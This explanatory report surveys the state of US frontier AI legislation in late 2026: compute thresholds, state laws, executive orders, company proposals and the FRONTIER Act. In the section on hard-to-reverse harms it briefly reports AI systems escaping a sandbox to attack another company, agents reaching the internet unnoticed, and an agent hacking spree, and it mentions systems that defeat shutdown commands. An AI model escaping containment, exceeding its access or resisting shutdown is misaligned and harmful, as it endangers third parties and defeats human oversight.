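# Federal standards for frontier AI models as a first step in US AI legislation

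## US AI law before a federal frontier statute

A federal frontier AI statute would set safety duties for the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models. Congress has not passed one. Since 2025, some members of Congress, AI companies and policy analysts have argued that the first major federal AI law should cover only those models and the catastrophic harms they could cause, leaving jobs, data centres, child safety and copyright to separate or later bills. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, and the White House has used executive orders, voluntary agreements and, in June 2026, export controls.

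### Frontier models and the compute threshold

The models at issue are general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data, and they can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. In law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than a set amount of computation to train, called the compute threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the three state laws and the first House draft all set this threshold at 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model, and most of the bills add heavier duties for "large" developers.

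An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training the developer's computers feed it text in small pieces, called tokens, and keep adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. As a rule of thumb each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. So the total is roughly

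operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only that fraction counts. The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Thirty thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and do useful work 40% of the time, would take a little over three months to reach 10^26. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

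The threshold counts total operations, not operations per second. Engineers use almost the same abbreviation for both, and even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrongly expands the unit as operations "per second".

Legislators care about whether a model can do dangerous things, and they use training computation as a proxy mostly for practical reasons. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and it is harder to dispute than a score on a test of, say, bioweapons knowledge. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot pay for training runs of that size. But better training methods produce the same ability with less computation, so a threshold fixed in a statute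 will gradually stop matching the level of ability its drafters had in mind.

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. This approach measures a dangerous ability directly, at least in one field, but it also means that a developer cannot tell from the text of the order whether its model is covered and has to ask.

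### No federal safety duties yet

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to assess or reduce the catastrophic risks of its models. State laws and federal bills define catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to dozens of deaths or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must still obey ordinary law, such as the statutes on fraud and computer crime, but those mostly apply after someone has done harm.

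The August 2026 edition of the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The tracker covers only selected topics, so it could have missed something, but later reporting agrees with it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier proposals "on the table", none of them law.

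### The state laws

California enacted a frontier AI law on its second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Wiener then introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported.

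All three have the same core. A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These are events such as the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters, which allow whoever holds them to run the model) or a loss of control over the model. The laws differ in the details that the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS compared:

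| Law | Signed | Time to report a critical safety incident | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 72 hours | Optional | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 72 hours | Required | $3 million for a repeat violation |

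CSIS concluded that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. Illinois fits that pattern less well. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. The Illinois legislature kept it, as a yearly audit by an independent third party, and the bill still passed with broad support, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Similar bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

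Some governors present these laws as a substitute for a federal one. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said at the signing (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). State officials have also gone to court. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of hacks by its AI agents that summer, accusing the company of obstructing state investigations and lacking proper safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

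### What the executive branch has done

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law, and it cannot impose new duties on a private company unless a statute authorizes them.

Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. Published in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and directs several agencies to oppose state AI laws. The Attorney General was to form a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considers onerous and withhold part of a federal broadband fund from the states that have them. Two of the president's advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress that would preempt, or displace, conflicting state laws. The proposal had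 to exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on the state's own use of AI.

None of this cancelled a state law, as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026. In March, the White House published its legislative recommendations, which covered far more than frontier models. The order had called for a framework that would also protect children, prevent censorship and respect copyright.

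The administration became more interested in frontier models after April 2026, when Anthropic made a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was considering an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes this as the first time under Trump that the White House had explored government review before release.

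Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is much milder. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had said 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

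Ten days later, on 12 June, the government appeared to go beyond voluntary measures when the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Anthropic's two leading models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both. It restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. As its title indicates, the article regards the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

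This episode indicates that, even without a frontier statute, the executive branch can take a frontier model off the market, at least for a few weeks, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. But Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be and does not require developers to look for dangers.

The White House has since returned to agreements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord takes its name from another executive order signed that day, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive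 order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Much of this resembles what the frontier bills would require, but a company can abandon a pledge without breaking any law.

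### How a bill becomes law, and when it expires

Members of Congress often begin with a discussion draft, a text they circulate for comment. It has no number and neither chamber can vote on it. Once a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject matter. Most bills never get past committee. Those that do still need time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House. The 11 AI bills that Saxena counted had stalled at this point.

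The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, but in the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must normally agree to end debate before a final vote, so a party with a slim majority needs votes from the other party. Certain budget bills are exempt. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws added it to one of these bills, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Both chambers have to pass identical text. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

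The current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the bill gets a new number and starts over in committee. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so different people will choose which bills get a hearing. A frontier statute passed in 2027 or 2028 will still need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

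### Narrow and broad bills

Below, a narrow bill covers only frontier models and catastrophic risk, while a broad bill adds other subjects. The narrow example is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it sets requirements according to the size of the frontier developer. The broad example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It combined frontier rules with provisions on workforce training, AI literacy and mass layoffs.

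"Narrow" refers to the range of subjects a bill covers, not its strictness. A bill can apply to only a few companies and still impose strict requirements on them. For example, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December, would prohibit the release of an advanced model without prior government approval.

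## Why start with the most capable models

Starting with frontier models involves choosing to regulate only the most capable models and choosing to regulate only the catastrophic harms they could cause. A bill can make the first choice without the second. In autumn 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. In an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" and stressed national security. But Blumenthal also wants the testers to look for threats to labour markets and civil liberties, according to Biometric Update. Arguments for a frontier-first law differ in which of the two choices they support.

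### The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals

Two of the companies that a frontier law would cover have published detailed proposals for one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that states have worked out common rules and that Congress should now adopt them for the whole country, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure unreleased model weights, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year.

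OpenAI would also go further than the states by having CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their release, once it has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wants CAISI to find ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

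In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines what each provision would need in order to work. Much of the blueprint depends on things that do not exist yet, including accepted tests for loss of control and self-improvement, a definition of "severe risk" and a supply of qualified auditors. These would take years to build, but Congress could displace state law at once, so for a while there might be no working rules at either level. Definitions alone can take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Khan considers the CAISI evaluation closer to advice than to a gate, and points out that the deadline rule makes it weakest when CAISI is busiest.

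Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) published a stricter proposal, its Advanced AI Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The most capable models; no figure | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens the other three |
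| Outside scrutiny | CAISI evaluation before release, yearly audit | Regular review by an independent evaluator, who publishes the results |
| Power to stop a model | None | An agency could block or restrict it, possibly only through a court |
| State laws | Congress displaces those on the same risks | Congress displaces them only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and only for the functions it covers |

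Anthropic's proposed computation threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, says models are improving so fast that transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic released a separate plan for workers and the economy at the same time, so it too separates frontier safety from other subjects.

### Harms that are hard to reverse

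Anthropic says it chose its four risks because the harm could be severe, would be difficult to reverse, and could plausibly come soon. Legislators usually regulate a technology after seeing how it goes wrong. When a lender's software discriminates against applicants, for example, a court can order compensation, the lender can fix the software, and Congress can use what it learns from the case to tighten the rules. An engineered pandemic would do too much harm for legislators to wait and learn from it, so any protection has to be in place beforehand, while the evidence is still incomplete.

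The argument depends on all three of Anthropic's conditions. Congress could wait for better evidence if the harm were severe but decades away, and the courts could deal with it if it were close but easy to repair.

Some risks are closer than others, and the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. At a Senate hearing that summer, Senator Maria Cantwell described how an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was running it, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In another case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

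These incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of a model. None was close to catastrophic, and victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems. A biological attack would be much harder to reverse, but there is less public evidence about that risk. In September, Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. That indicates a risk of misuse, but not how much a model would have added to what those scientists could already do.

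Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, describe mass panic as the worst setting for making policy. Their examples of alarm include Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. His estimate is one person's judgement, and Congress should not treat it as a measurement. But a much lower figure would still support early rules. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, though nobody knows whether one in a thousand is too high or too low.

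A commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further and claims that every lost day threatens humanity, and that Congress should not let a dispute over state laws derail a bill. But the argument from irreversibility also applies to the statute itself. Khan names preemption and the design of institutions as the parts that Congress would find hardest to revisit. The argument therefore gives Congress good reason to require testing and incident reporting early, but much less reason to rush to permanently displace state law.

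### Existing law and company promises

Ordinary law mostly applies after harm occurs, which is good enough for many everyday AI harms, such as fraud. But a developer whose model has poor safeguards against helping to make a weapon may break no federal law until someone uses it to make one. Even then, the law may punish only the attacker. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, makes this argument for federal testing. He wants policy to move toward preventing harm and away from relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

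The three state laws fill part of this gap by imposing duties before anything goes wrong. But those duties mostly concern what a company writes down, publishes and reports. No law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Wimbish and Dayen's article has the subheading "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Liability can indeed prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care. But it works less well for catastrophes. A company with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion, even if its model causes $500 billion in damage, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger loss. Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used. And payment afterwards,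 as Khan notes, does not undo the event. California sued OpenAI in November only after the hacks had taken place. Khan still regards liability as the part that would give the other duties force, and criticises OpenAI for treating it in a sentence or two. Courts are therefore useful alongside a frontier law but are a poor replacement for one.

The other alternative to new law is for companies to police themselves, which House Speaker Mike Johnson came to favour. In June he was "very optimistic" about a national framework that would protect people without stifling innovation (Bloomberg Law, *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*, 2026). By 13 September he was urging Congress to resist any emergency moratorium (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). One reason he gave was that China would overtake the United States if the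 government began regulating AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

On 29 September, before a White House meeting with AI executives, Johnson said of possible guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary." He expected companies to act because they "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to reassure investors and the public (Political Wire, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’*, 2026). After the meeting he promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

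Not everyone in his party agrees. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also rejects a moratorium but said the federal government needs "a much bigger role" (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

Some evidence supports Johnson's view. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release in April, at some commercial cost, though no law required it to. CSIS thinks the episode shows both the promise and the limits of self-governance, because another company could have decided differently and no authority could have stopped it.

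Developers' wider safety record is worse. ARI says that each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. In September, Sanders's office argued that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken no meaningful steps to honour their pledges to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. ARI and Sanders are both campaigning for regulation, as is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The institute's 2025 index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI separately rated the maturity of companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34%.

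Johnson's worry about China applies most to rules that delay releases. Publishing a framework or reporting a stolen model takes little time away from development. Strong competition is also a reason to doubt voluntary restraint, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. A Brookings commentary describes relying only on self-regulation as somewhere "between naïveté and hubris" and calls on Congress to require certified outside audits, with criminal and civil penalties for serious violations.

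### Few companies, and who writes their rules

A frontier law would leave most of the industry alone, which is one of Daniel King's main arguments for the FRONTIER Act. King is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The vast majority of companies would have no duties under the act because they do not build frontier models, and the burden on the rest would rise with their size.

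Oversight is also easier because there are few frontier labs, about five by Khan's count. She suggests that government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker than creating a private industry of licensed auditors and would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. She also accepts that a law covering only a few catastrophic risks is in principle easier to administer. But loss of control and self-improvement, two of the risks at the centre of OpenAI's blueprint, have no accepted measurements. An agency would have to develop that science before it could tell whether a model was safe, however often it inspected the labs.

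A small group of companies can also influence the rules more easily. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios expected new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the companies talk about slowing down because of their finances, and see a cartel forming in efforts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to set up a joint standards body.

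Another worry is that costly rules could keep out new competitors. OpenAI says a framework should not fix today's industry structure in law. Khan replies that audits and evaluations could still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up when it reaches the frontier, and that the outcome depends on a threshold OpenAI does not specify. Anthropic's proposal is easier to check because it exempts a company until it earns $500 million or spends $1 billion a year on research. Even a $10 million compliance bill would be 1% of a $1 billion research budget, so the rules are unlikely to keep many competitors out at that level.

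Another version is harder to answer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would design its methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan thinks this gives the companies more lasting influence than the statute's wording does, because whoever defines the test for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI would probably have to hire from the labs too, since few other people have the skills. Khan therefore wants published methods, independent checks and a public body that makes the final decisions, and she notes that OpenAI's hiring proposals lack rules on conflicts of interest. ARI wants the government to set the standards and do the first assessments itself, handing work to approved private assessors only if a sound market develops.

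These objections concern how a frontier law might work, and they would also apply to a broad law that needed the same tests. But Khan also objects to starting with frontier models at all. OpenAI's idea of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the subjects that impose continuing costs on a company selling products. She calls the narrow scope "defensible" because it covers the gravest harms and "convenient" because it shifts the burden from the developers to the government.

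A rule can be sound even when a company has an interest in it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would leave states free to legislate on several other subjects, including the protection of children. But because of that interest, a company's support for a frontier law is weak evidence that the harms the law omits matter less.

### What existing rules have in common

Congress could build on existing rules. CSIS compared nine texts to see how much they agree, in an analysis covering developments through June 2026. Six were state bills: those enacted in California, New York and Illinois, those pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's vetoed SB 1047. The others were the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that AI companies signed in 2024, and Anthropic's earlier proposal for a transparency law.

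All nine required developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also required security measures such as protecting model weights. Seven protected whistleblowers, and most required incident reports, though the timetables varied.

The texts differ much more in what they regulate. SB 1047 put duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers, while the California and New York laws cover only developers. The European Union applies its heaviest duties to models trained with 10^25 operations or more and can add smaller models individually. It also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which none of the American bills cover. The state laws also differ on outside evaluation.

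OpenAI treats the states' agreement as a consensus for Congress to adopt, and House drafters have already borrowed from it. The Future of Privacy Forum found that parts of the Great American AI Act draft aligned with the state laws, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found that some of the draft's transparency provisions copied California's SB 53 almost word for word.

The nine texts share the same four measures, but this agreement carries less weight than it would if nine legislatures had reached it separately. Only three of the nine are state laws, one is a company's proposal and another is a set of company pledges. CSIS also found that the texts developed together, with input from the same companies, experts and civil society groups. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Later state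 bills also dropped the provisions that had caused the most trouble in earlier ones. CSIS describes the shared measures as a "minimum common denominator" acceptable to those involved, and doubts that they are enough.

The CSIS comparison also covers only frontier rules, so it does not show whether there is more agreement on frontier safety than on, for example, protecting children from chatbots. It does show that legislators have tested wording for the four measures and that companies already do much of what the measures require. Both facts make the measures easier to pass. Anything stronger would require Congress to legislate on disputed points. Khan expects even the shared measures to need considerable drafting, because the existing rules use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

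### What the federal government knows

Suppose a model gives detailed instructions for altering a virus. To judge whether the instructions are dangerous, a tester has to know whether they would work, which steps weapons makers find difficult, and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Some of that knowledge is classified, and much of the expertise is in federal laboratories, so no state has equivalent resources.

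Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this case at a hearing a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she wants federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and from specialists in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, said the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts and should use them all. He opposed letting companies certify themselves, saying that no other field handles massive safety concerns with paperwork.

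OpenAI agrees that the federal government should do the testing. Lehane argues that states should not have to make national security decisions for the whole country or carry out highly technical reviews.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who does not work for a company the law would cover, argues that AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, heavy government intervention may be necessary, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to carry it out. Agencies cannot acquire the necessary skill in days or even months, so he thinks Congress should begin building it now, even if the first rules are mild. Bullock opposed the June draft because it displaced too many state laws, but he thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an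 excellent first step".

In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors under a law that requires only "generally accepted" standards and competence, so auditors will have a reason to compete by being undemanding. Bullock says the federal Commerce Department could write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards, and withdraw the licence of an auditor who broke them. It could also set a minimum quality for the frameworks developers publish. He says xAI complies with California's law even though its framework describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms.

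The government's biologists, intelligence analysts and nuclear specialists work for different agencies, and the staff of a Commerce Department office testing a model would need clearances and formal channels to receive what they know. Khan says that usable arrangements for this do not yet exist. She adds that testing also requires access to models, up-to-date methods and people who understand them, most of which the companies hold. The department may also lack the will to act, since Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock argues that a later, more willing administration could still use the statute.

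CAISI and the National Security Agency already test models, but a statute could provide steady funding, published criteria and a right of appeal, which a voluntary testing agreement cannot guarantee. Without legislation, Bullock expects more decisions like the export-control order against Anthropic in June. In that case, officials seemed to have been surprised and gave the company no due process.

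The argument is strongest for testing models for weapons and cyber risks. It is weaker for requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, since states can require both without classified knowledge. It is also not a reason to address privacy or discrimination later.

### Pausing first, or studying first

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar agree that the most capable models are the urgent problem but think the usual proposals are far too mild. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence or has certain dangerous abilities, such as defeating commands to shut it down. It would also halt all other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in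 prison. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

This bill is also narrow in subject matter, and it reflects the argument from irreversible harm more fully than most of the alternatives do. If a company may be about to build something it cannot control, a published framework will not stop the company. People who describe the danger in those terms need to explain why they propose only disclosure. Anthropic proposes an intermediate approach that lets development continue but allows the government to block a model when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe.

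The pause also has practical problems. It would last until the new agency had hired staff and agreed on rules, which could take years if Bullock is right about how slowly governments build expertise. The agency would also need a way to decide when a system surpasses human intelligence, and there is no accepted test even for loss of control. Meanwhile, developers in other countries could continue their work. Sanders and Casar would address this with international agreements and export controls, but neither would be in place when the pause began.

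Zoë Baird, a former counsellor to the US commerce secretary, thinks Congress is not yet ready to write the main law. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, independent experts, and public interest and company representatives. The commission would have six months to deliver a first report, and would work out what the federal government should do, what AI developers and users should be responsible for, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. CSIS found that existing frontier rules differ on who should bear duties, so the commission would need to work on at least that question.

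Her precedents are the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Years before 2001, the earlier commission recommended that intelligence agencies turn toward threats such as terrorism, so a good report evidently does not guarantee that the government will act in time. The later commission began its work after the attacks, whereas a frontier law should be in place before a disaster.

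Baird wanted the work to start last autumn so that the new Congress would be ready to legislate by spring. A commission that Congress created in January 2027 would deliver its first report in July. But she wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers embedded in the companies "right away". The president cannot impose either on a private company without authority from Congress, so these first steps would probably need their own small statute on frontier models.

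## How the Great American AI Act was cut down to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Four House colleagues joined them: Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters. On 23 July, the same six members introduced the 74-page FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier developers and the state laws that apply to them. Both texts and many of the comments made in between are public, so readers can compare what the sponsors removed with what their critics disliked.

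In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed published on the day of the June release, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI raised urgent questions about national security, accountability, jobs and privacy. The bill was long because it was meant to address most of these questions.

### The four titles

The House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has 46 sections after the short title, grouped into four parts called titles. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes what each section does.

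Title I, on frontier governance, would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to check them. It would also protect whistleblowers, write CAISI into law and stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. But even this title contains provisions that have little to do with frontier models. One would raise the maximum fines in the federal fraud and money-laundering statutes from $1 million to $2 million and increase penalties when the offender uses AI. Another would order the Commerce Department to study whether the government pressures AI companies to restrict speech.

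Title II, on the workforce, has 22 of the 46 sections. It would fund AI education, improve data collection on how AI affects jobs, and require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs.

Title III covers cybersecurity. It would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust concerns, and give grants to maintainers of widely used open-source software.

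Title IV covers research and international cooperation. It would set up a programme with the national laboratories to test AI systems, give researchers data and computing power, and form coalitions with friendly governments on technical standards. It would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, review liquid cooling for data centres.

### Objections in June

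Most opposition was to preemption, and it began before anyone outside the negotiations could read the text. In a May letter, Tech Oversight Project (2026) warned that preemption might threaten state laws such as Massachusetts's law against deepfake revenge porn. ArcaMax reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea.

On the day of the release, Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal". The ACLU said the clause could block state rules on privacy and discrimination as well as on AI safety. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state legislators were also worried.

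Labour unions also opposed the draft. In a joint statement, the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to the AI industry that blocked responsible state laws. Preemption also divided Republicans. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

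On 18 June more than 130 organisations asked the leaders of both parties to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They included large unions, consumer groups, child-safety campaigns and several associations of musicians and writers. Their letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), praised the draft's funding for workforce training and AI literacy, its work on federal standards and its transparency rules. But the groups regarded the ban on state regulation as the heart of the proposal and the rest as "wrapping". They argued that Congress could pass all the measures they praised separately, without the ban.

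Other critics thought the draft covered too little. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected the draft within hours, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". *Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) lists Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer as the commission's co-chairs. Lieu later said the draft would not work "because there's a lot of issues it does not cover", and promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

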